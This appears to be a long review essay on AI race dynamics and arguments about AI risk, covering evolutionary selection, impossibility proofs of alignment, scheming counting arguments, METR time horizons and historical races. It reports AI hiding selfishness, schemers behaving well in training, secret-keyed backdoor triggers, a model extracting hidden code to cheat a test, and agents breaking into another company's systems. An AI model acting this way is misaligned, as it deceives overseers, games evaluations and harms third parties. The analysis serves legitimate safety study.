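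Barnett and colleagues give another reason to doubt the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain very little of the information in its brain. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Developers may therefore be able to shape an AI's behaviour more closely than a breeder can shape a dog's.

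#### What breeders don't notice

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI for its ability to kill. The best answer to their argument is that breeders can also get traits nobody asked for, as in their own example of potato varieties that turned out poisonous because breeders didn't understand the genetics. They use the example to show that people have often selected deliberately without understanding what they were breeding, but deliberate selection didn't prevent the harm. A company that selects AI agents for profit and test scores might likewise favour agents that gather influence or hide their mistakes, although it wants neither.

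Such agents would be selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense, but not necessarily in Boudry and Friederich's, which requires an AI to have its own continued existence as an unconditional goal. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "selfish" means. Domestication makes AI less likely to develop an animal's survival instinct, but it protects less against AI that takes control away from people because this is profitable for its owners.

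Boudry and Friederich also consider AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They object that this could make the argument circular, since an AI would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide it. The objection only partly succeeds. Selection always works on variants that arose for other reasons, so a few slightly selfish systems would be enough to start with. In the example above, the trait would spread if concealment kept the share that people remove below 9%. But Boudry and Friederich are right that selfishness would then have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

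#### Aeroplanes and reactors

Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not erode safety when customers want it and regulators and courts enforce it. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than almost any other source, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards.

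These cases refute the claim that competition always selects for danger. They are less reassuring about AI, because a careless airline kills its own passengers, who can choose another airline, while most victims of an AI disaster would not be customers of the company that caused it. Airlines and regulators also learned from each crash, but nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor, since engineers know the main ways reactors fail and AI could do harm in a great many ways.

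Boudry and Friederich leave aside a different argument for power-seeking AI, instrumental convergence. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources, so an AI might seek both even if selection never shaped it. Boudry reports that he now worries less about evolution producing selfish AI, while Friederich remains worried about other routes to disaster.

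### Selection among societies

Boudry argues that even hostile states have no use for AI that might turn on its makers. That is true of what states want, but competition may limit what they can safely refuse. Allan Dafoe's 2015 article *On Technological Determinism* examines this possibility. Technological determinists hold that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe proposes a mechanism that could make this partly true, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. A society can turn down a technology that would make it richer or better armed, but it then risks losing out to societies that adopt it. Japan's rulers, for example, kept most foreigners out for over two centuries, but within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853, Japan was building a modern army and modern industry.

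Dafoe argues that determinists and those who stress social choice can both be right under different conditions, the most important of which is the scale of analysis. Competition may leave few alternatives over centuries and across many societies, but people's choices can matter a great deal within one company or one decade. An AI race among a handful of competitors over a few years is closer to the small scale, where Dafoe's mechanism is weakest.

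Selection among societies also requires many rounds in which some societies fail and others survive. It can explain why states adopt weapons that work. But if one state's AI ruined every state at once, no society that had been more careful would be left to replace it, so selection can't eliminate that kind of mistake.

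## Arguments from information theory and computational complexity

In race models, the disaster probability q is either fixed or falls as developers take more care. Some writers claim to have proved that care can't lower it much, because nobody can specify, check or steer a sufficiently capable AI. If they are right, q is high no matter who wins the race or how slowly developers go.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping of these claims, calling safe machine learning a logical contradiction. Three of its five "pillars of impossibility" are that safe systems are infinitely rare, that nobody can check a system's safety in a reasonable time, and that safety rules contain more information than a network can store.

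A developer may have a safe AI and no way to prove it. Limits on checking therefore make q uncertain, but a claim that q is high needs other support.

### Too many rules to store

The usual measure of the information in a rule book is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about a million bits long. Yao argues that real-world safety consists of a mass of arbitrary laws and taboos that, like the coin tosses, no short program could reproduce, and that storing them would take more capacity than any feasible network has available for them.

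Yao gives no figure for either quantity. As a rough check, a million pages of rules, at 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, come to 2.4 × 10¹⁰ bits. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, over 600 times as much. This doesn't refute the claim, because much of that space has other uses and many rules are unwritten, but an AI can also look rules up, as lawyers do.

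The claim also conflicts with another part of the same paper. To show that safe behaviour is rare, Yao assumes that only one function is safe, for example the one that outputs 0 for every input. A one-line program computes that function, so it needs almost no storage. Yao could reply that a system that always outputs 0 is useless, and that behaviour that is both safe and useful takes many bits to store. That is probably true, but networks already store a great deal of information about useful behaviour.

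Yao's second argument about specification, the "Enumeration Paradox", starts from the claim that developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule. Yao argues that teaching a system safety would then require examples covering every rule, which only someone with the full list could supply. The same reasoning implies that no network could learn to recognise cats, but networks do learn this. Learning works when a system extends a pattern correctly to new cases, and whether it does so for safety is an empirical question. Rare disasters are a harder problem, because if one case in a million is disastrous, a developer needs about three million random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Developers can make up such cases deliberately, but only the ones they think of.

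Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that there may be no fixed target to specify, a problem that arises before that of storage. People disagree about values, their values change, and widespread use of AI may change them further. Aiming only to prevent catastrophes, which nearly everyone might agree on, would still require identifying catastrophic risks in advance, and in Großmann's view this is difficult in a society where small changes can have large effects.

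### Checking every program and checking one

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever does harm. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if M stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing had proved impossible.

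Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to how they are written, so we can still count a program's lines. Like Turing's proof, it rules out only a method that works for every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), but point out that developers can build systems out of parts they have already proved safe. For example, a developer can add a filter that replaces any network output it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then never produces a rejected output, whatever the network does. The difficulty is now in writing a filter that recognises harm.

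A network of fixed size also always finishes its calculation, so in principle a developer could test every input. But an input of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. A network that runs in a loop, as an AI agent does, may never stop, so Melo and colleagues recommend limiting the number of steps.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this protects only one fixed system. An AGI that rewrites itself becomes a new system each time, and no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe. It rules out a single certificate that covers every version the AGI might become. Developers could instead check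 each new version before running it, but this would be slow. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every such remedy gives up some generality, speed or certainty.

#### How hard is hard?

Yao also claims that checking safety is intractable for systems of limited size. The argument uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class coNP if, whenever the answer is no, there is a counterexample that a computer can check quickly. Whether a system is safe on every input is such a problem, because a single harmful input proves that the answer is no. The hardest problems in the class are called coNP-complete, and no known method solves every case of them quickly.

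Deciding whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables is a coNP-complete problem. Yao turns any formula with m variables into an AI that receives m bits and behaves safely exactly when those bits make the formula true. The AI is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast safety checker would also solve the coNP-complete problem quickly.

The construction works only for an extremely strict standard of safety. A formula that ever fails does so on at least one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, because even at that rate a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail every 11.6 days. This standard falls in the intractable region only for simple systems, whereas Yao says it does so for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is below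 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and even at m = 29 a computer can easily test all 537 million inputs. For longer inputs, the proof doesn't cover this standard, and three billion random tests without a failure would be good evidence that a system meets it.

Random tests are informative only if they resemble the inputs the system will meet in use. Yao argues that a highly capable AI will seek out the rare cases in which it fails, so good average performance is not reassuring. This is a good argument against relying on random tests, but it confuses the worst input with the worst system. If an AI looks for dangerous inputs, then its behavior on the worst input matters. But the coNP result is about the system that is hardest to check, and a network that developers actually train may be much easier to check.

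Engineers often solve problems that are intractable in the worst case. For example, programs called SAT solvers can determine whether logical formulas with many thousands of variables can be satisfied, although no known method is fast on every formula. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which makes it about as hard in the worst case as the problem SAT solvers address. In the same paper, they verified properties of 300-neuron networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Worst-case hardness proofs therefore leave open how hard it is to check today's language models, and so does the success with these small networks, because language models are vastly larger.

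Großmann concedes that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and argues that they are the right standard for a general guarantee, since such a guarantee must hold even in rare cases. That is correct, but a race could go well without a general guarantee, because the winner would need only one system that was safe enough.

Someone might also deliberately design a developer's AI to be hard to check. Yao sketches an AI with a hidden trap whose trigger depends on a secret key, and argues that finding the trap would require breaking the encryption. In Yao's version, about half of all inputs set off the trap, so ten random tests would reveal it 99.9% of the time. Random tests could miss a much rarer trigger. This worry is serious if an AI is already trying to deceive its developers, but then the deception makes q high, and the proof only explains why the developers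 might not notice it.

### A controller as complex as what it controls

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out a limit on control in 1956, the law of requisite variety. Suppose that a regulator chooses a response to each disturbance, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator with two responses to six disturbances can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than three. It needs six responses, one for each disturbance, to hold the outcome constant. If an AI can act in far more ways than its overseers can respond to, the law seems to imply that they can't control it.

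However, the law's condition often fails. A circuit breaker has only two positions, but it protects a house from many different faults because cutting the power deals with all of them. Switching off an AI would work the same way if someone noticed the danger in time and the AI couldn't prevent the shutdown. People can also reduce the variety they have to deal with, for instance by restricting an AI to a list of approved actions, though this makes the AI less useful.

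Gumbau Mezquita makes the related argument that any supervisor able to audit a general AGI must itself be a general AGI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. Yao goes further in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), a follow-up to *The Alignment Trap*. Universal approximators are networks that can come as close as we like to any continuous function, given enough size and the right parameters. Yao argues that only a universal approximator could detect another's failures, and that every useful one is itself full of failures.

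A particular network computes only one of the functions available to its type, so Yao's conclusion doesn't follow from what universal approximators can do. Supervising can also take less ability than acting. A short program can check every step of a mathematical proof that no person could have found, so a limited supervisor could refuse any action that came without a proof of safety. However, an AI might be unable to prove the safety of most useful actions.

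### Rare is not the same as unlikely

Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's parameters form a set of measure zero, and that training would therefore almost never find one. Measure zero means that a randomly chosen setting has no chance of being safe, just as a dart has no chance of hitting a line without thickness. Unlike the results on checking, this claim would bear directly on q.

In the proof, each setting of a network's parameters has a safety margin, and the network counts as safe if its margin reaches a required minimum. Yao argues that a small change to the parameters can always push the margin below the minimum. But Yao assumes that the margin varies continuously with the parameters, so if the minimum is 1 and a network's margin is 2, every sufficiently small change leaves the margin above 1. The network is then surrounded by a region of safe networks, so the safe set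 doesn't have measure zero.

Yao extends the claim from perfect safety to small error rates, but that proof reverses a subset relation. It treats the systems with an error rate of at most 1% as a subset of those with some lower rate, such as 0.1%, when the lower-rate systems are the subset. Yao's experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 random simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao presents this as support, but if the set of such policies had measure zero, random sampling would almost never find even one.

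If safe systems are possible but very rare, their rarity alone doesn't show that developers can't build them. There are 65,536 ways to assign a yes or no answer to every combination of four yes-or-no inputs. Only one of them answers yes exactly when all four inputs are yes, but an engineer can build it from three logic gates. Correct programs are also a tiny share of all possible programs, but people can write them because they don't choose programs at random. The argument in Yao's follow-up paper explicitly starts from "a randomly chosen network", but developers don't choose networks at random either. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for nature to have found them at random.

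#### The counting argument for scheming

A dispute about misaligned AI depends on the same step. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. He considered the argument that an AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, but an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

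In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to this argument by using the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10⁴³⁰’⁰⁹⁶’⁵⁶¹ functions fit all the examples, and nearly all of them get other sums wrong. Counting would lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but networks trained this way generalise.

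Training can also produce networks that fail on new cases. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. Some of these networks had parameters close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right, yet ordinary training avoided them.

Some readers replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings rather than functions. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function, and simple functions have more settings than complicated ones. If we count settings, we should expect networks to generalise. Whether we should also expect schemers depends on whether scheming is simple to learn, which nobody has settled.

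A more damaging reply is that a capable schemer would give the right answers on tests, whereas a network that has only memorised its examples fails on new sums. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's point that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of an AI's goals. The reply assumes the AI can already plan and deceive, so it shows how we could miss a schemer without showing that training tends to produce one. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument doesn't justify a figure that low, because refuting one reason to expect scheming isn't strong evidence against it.

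*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses a puzzle about circles to explain why the count alone settles so little. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify how the line is chosen, and the same is true of a random AI. The post still gives counting some weight as evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train real systems.

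### Advice that helps both sides

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove a narrower result about misuse. In their model, an AI advises a defender and an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed, and who can't always work out their best strategies alone. Three conditions can't all hold:

- The AI always gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy.
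- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't have enough information to work out his.
- The advice is public, so both of them can read and use it.

This is because the attacker can use the advice to find the defender's best strategy, then solve a set of linear equations to find his own. Mattsson and colleagues assume that he can solve such equations and any problem the defender can solve.

Public advice can be worthless even when private advice is valuable. In one example, a treasure lies in one of two places and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and if both find it, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only one player, the defender, where to look, she gets 3/4 on average, but if it tells both, she gets 1/2 again.

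The AI can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing what to reveal. Another game has four equally likely situations, two in which only the defender's choice matters and two in which only the attacker's does. If the AI reveals everything, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2. If it identifies the situation only when her choice matters, her expected payoff rises to 3/4. A developer could also vet its users or make the advice less exact.

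Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that such models may reveal little about real AI. The theorem rules out a perfect combination of helpfulness and safety, but they say it is less clear how to measure the trade-off, such as how much harm an AI would prevent by being slightly less helpful. They chose games of pure conflict because "helpful" and "harmful" have precise meanings there, not because most interactions are like that. Their AI also has unlimited ability, unlike any real one. They accept that computational complexity may be the wrong way to measure the trade-off and that their model may be wrong for the problem. The model does not yield a value for q, even for misuse.

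### Why not wait?

Even if better proofs showed that nobody can make a highly capable AI safe enough, a race need not end in disaster, because the developers could decline to build one. Yao lists this among three ways forward: limit AI to what people can verify, accept the risk, or find methods that don't rely on verification. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for stopping AI development until somebody solves the alignment problem.

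These results support a prediction about races only if we also assume that competition removes the option of waiting. Mattsson and colleagues remark that market pressure discourages developers from deliberately making their advice less useful, but this observation about incentives is not part of their proofs. The assumption has to come from the models of races, which differ on whether it holds. In Tan's model, waiting is pointless because the rival deploys anyway, but in Fudenberg and Koh's models, each firm may wait if it expects the other to do the same.

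If every competitor believed an impossibility proof, their estimates of q would rise, perhaps past the threshold at which the two-player game becomes a stag hunt. But they would also give up more by holding back, because a pause that can never lead to safe AI has to be permanent. In the numerical example of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the lowest hazard at which firms can sustain pacing would rise from 5% to 10% a year if safety never advanced. At a hazard of 7%, firms could therefore sustain pacing if they expected safety research to succeed, but would race if they thought it hopeless.

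## Predicting from trends and from past races

Nearly every argument so far has depended on a quantity that nobody has measured, such as the probability of disaster or the trust between competitors. People who predict from observation try to do without these quantities. If AI's abilities have grown at a steady rate through many changes of method, they will probably keep growing at about that rate, whatever the cause. If scientists who race one another do worse work, AI developers probably will too. Anyone can also check such forecasts within a few years, which is hard with a claim about superintelligence.

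### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known trend comes from METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the agents' results. The chance of success on a task of length t is roughly

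1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is not the time an AI spends working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Horizons have grown exponentially, but the rate depends on which models we include. The doubling times in the table come from METR's January update (METR 2026). The other columns show what each rate implies, starting from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A working month is 167 hours.

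| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

A long window contains more data. A short one is better if something has changed, such as how developers train models, but with few points it is hard to tell a change from noise. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and its later results give about 188 days for the full series and 129 since 2023, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

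Even so, the trend has predicted horizons fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 60 minutes. A forecaster who applied the long-run doubling time to it would have predicted about 157 minutes for November 2025. METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729. The forecaster would have correctly predicted continued growth but underestimated the horizon by a factor of two. None of the race models predicts whether horizons will keep growing or by how much.

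The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of window. In January METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take them eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

### Running out of tasks

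By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which made it hard to measure how much more they could do. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

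METR released a new version of its time horizon plot in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

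This fits an earlier warning from Epoch AI, a research group, which found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can easily train models on them. Progress elsewhere may be slower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) now provides some evidence from real work. It estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If a 16-hour horizon applied to this work, the formula above (with b = 1) would predict a success rate of about 73% on a six-hour task. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

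He is probably right about the level, because METR says its tasks are tidier than most jobs and need less background knowledge. His case against rapid growth is weaker, because OpenAI's own success rates at least roughly doubled in seven months.

### Ability and care

A time horizon measures what an AI model can do, not how carefully its developer behaves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's capability and its safety level are separate variables, and the same growth in capability can go with more care or less. Rapid progress might make a small lead more decisive, which would encourage haste, or it might convince developers that the danger is high.

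OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September 2026, and that growth picked up after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The capability figures alone would not have been enough to predict when that would happen.

Capability trends also depend on the choices we want to predict. Horizons grow because developers keep training larger and better models. If they agreed to pause, growth would slow or stop, so we can't use past growth as evidence that they won't agree.

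### When the policy changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised a common way of advising governments. Economists would fit a statistical model to data from years under one policy, then use it to predict the effects of a different policy. Lucas argued that people would change their behaviour in response to the new policy, so the patterns in the earlier data might disappear. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

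His best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is 6% when inflation matches expectations, and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand and hire more workers. If people expect 2% inflation and it reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 5%. A government that looked only at the data might keep inflation at 4% permanently to hold unemployment at 5%. But people would come to expect 4% inflation and unemployment would return to 6%, so a real pattern in the data would disappear once the government tried to exploit it.

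Economists therefore build structural models, which predict how people would behave under the new policy from what they want and know. The problem these models address could also arise with AI. Suppose that, in the past, developers that delayed a release by a month lost 5% of their customers to faster rivals. A government might infer that if it required an extra month of testing, every developer would lose 5% of its customers. But if the law applied to all of them, no rival would gain a month's lead, and the loss might almost vanish.

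The Lucas critique doesn't justify ignoring trends. Lucas accepted that the models he criticised could forecast well in the short run, while policies stayed the same. When policies change, a structural model improves on a trend only if its own assumptions still hold.

A forecast can also change what people do, even without a new policy. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The industry adopted it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore said it had become more or less self-fulfilling because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. METR's chart may be starting to have a similar effect. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic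 as fighting to outdo each other's scores. A trend that competitors are trying to keep up with can be very steady, but it may end abruptly if they stop trying.

### Do competitors cut corners?

We can learn about care from past races only in fields where someone has measured it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found one in structural biology, where scientists compete to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores measure how well the scientists did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

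Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its future citations from facts that scientists knew before they started work on it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

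Hill and Stein tested whether the work on important proteins was worse because those proteins are harder to study. Controlling for complexity made little difference. They also looked at government-funded groups whose job is to cover a wide variety of proteins and who care less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the poor quality, these groups should have had the same problem, but among them the link between potential and low quality was weaker. In a survey experiment that randomly varied the level of competition, scientists who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

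This is good evidence that competition itself reduces care. A race can also make people hurry without being winner-take-all, since these scientists had little to lose. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that lost such a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work.

But other scientists later recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could redo an AI race after losing control of a superintelligence. An AI developer that understood this would have more reason to be careful than a biologist has, so the study can show the direction of competition's effect but not its size for a developer who feared disaster.

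#### Do drug companies race?

Hill and Stein list a 1994 paper by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson among the few empirical studies of innovation races. Cockburn and Henderson used internal records from ten large drug companies to test whether the companies were racing. If they were, a company should have adjusted its spending on a type of drug when its rivals changed theirs.

Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak connection between rival drug companies' research investments after accounting for scientific advances that made a field attractive to every company at once. A company's research also tended to go better when its rivals' research did, which suggests that companies learned from one another's results. In a race, by contrast, a rival's success would leave a company with less to win.

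When several AI companies increase their spending together, they may therefore be responding to the same opportunity instead of to each other. Drug research is an imperfect comparison, though, because several companies can profit from different drugs for the same disease. If the first company to build AGI gained lasting control, AI companies would have much more reason to react to each other than drug companies do.

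### Arms races and war

Arms races between states have a longer record, but scholars disagree about what it shows. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82%) ended in war. Only 3 of the other 71 disputes (4%) ended in war.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of countries in the two world wars as a separate case, so a few very large wars produced most of his result. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that most of the wars did not follow one. In later studies, Susan Sample again found that build-ups made war more likely, mainly before nuclear weapons existed.

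Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that arms races cause wars, because states that expect to fight have reason to arm. For AI, this literature is mainly relevant to the risk of war between the competitors. It contains no case of a weapon escaping everyone's control.

### The atomic bomb and recombinant DNA

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would get one first. But in 1942 the German army gave up control of its nuclear research, having concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States spent about $2 billion on its project, even though Germany had nearly stopped competing.

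In November 1944 American investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July.

Some of this fits the race models well. Fudenberg and Koh show that slow news about a rival can keep a race going, and here a mistaken belief kept the project going for years. But the project continued even after the news arrived, because by then it had other purposes, including the war against Japan. Better information about China's progress might likewise not slow an American AI project that had since gained other reasons to continue.

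In 1974, by contrast, biologists largely held off on risky experiments when other scientists asked them to, although each of them could have gained by being first. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that altered bacteria could spread disease. That July, Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

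In 1977 a team at the University of California, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team then destroyed the material and started again. The NIH later relaxed its guidelines as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

Like the biologists in Hill and Stein's study, these biologists wanted credit for being first, so a reward for speed doesn't by itself prevent restraint. But the pause was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment. In addition, the NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke its rules, and no agency has that power over both American and Chinese AI developers.

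### Which past case is relevant?

| Past case | What the competitors did | An important difference from an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Worked less carefully when competition was stronger | Others could redo poor work |
| Drug research | Reacted only weakly to rivals' spending | Several companies could succeed |
| Atomic bomb | Carried on after learning that the rival was far behind | The country was at war |
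| Recombinant DNA | Paused, then worked under rules | One agency funded much of the research |

The choice among these cases can determine the forecast. Suppose someone thinks that AI developers have a 60% chance of pausing if they resemble the biologists of 1974 and a 5% chance if they resemble the builders of the atomic bomb. The forecast is about 33% if the two comparisons seem equally good, and 16% if the bomb comparison seems four times as good. Similarly, the share of arms races that lead to war is 82% by Wallace's way of counting and about 25% by Diehl's.

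A past case is relevant when the causes of its outcome are also present in the new case. Surface similarity is a poor guide to this. AI resembles the atomic bomb in being a powerful technology with military uses, but the protein study is a better comparison for predicting whether a company will shorten its tests, because it isolates the effect of competition on how carefully researchers work. The study is nearly useless for predicting whether two states will keep an agreement, since the biologists had no agreement to keep.

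To judge that, we need some idea of what produced the outcome, so we need structural arguments again. A forecaster who picks the Manhattan Project over Asilomar because states have no authority above them is relying on a premise about incentives, even if the forecast contains no model. The known cases are also a biased sample, because nobody would have survived to record a race that killed everyone, and historians write far more about dramatic races than about technologies that people quietly decided not to build.

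### How forecasters have done

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived, and that a forecaster who does well on short, precise questions may still do badly on long, vague ones. They cite a 2015 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found no difference between predictions by experts, predictions by non-experts, and past predictions that had already failed.

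Between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116, which is still 69 years later than the answer to the similar-sounding first question. Sarma and colleagues therefore rate specific dates as a weak signal, but they rate the general shift towards earlier dates as robust because it appears across surveys, prediction markets and models.

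That second rating may be too generous. Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if the methods are independent, and Sarma and colleagues warn elsewhere in the review that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

Some well-informed forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress in short-term forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, with a most likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. But METR's measurements became unreliable at 16 hours, which is below her median, so that set of tasks can't be used to determine how wrong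 she was.

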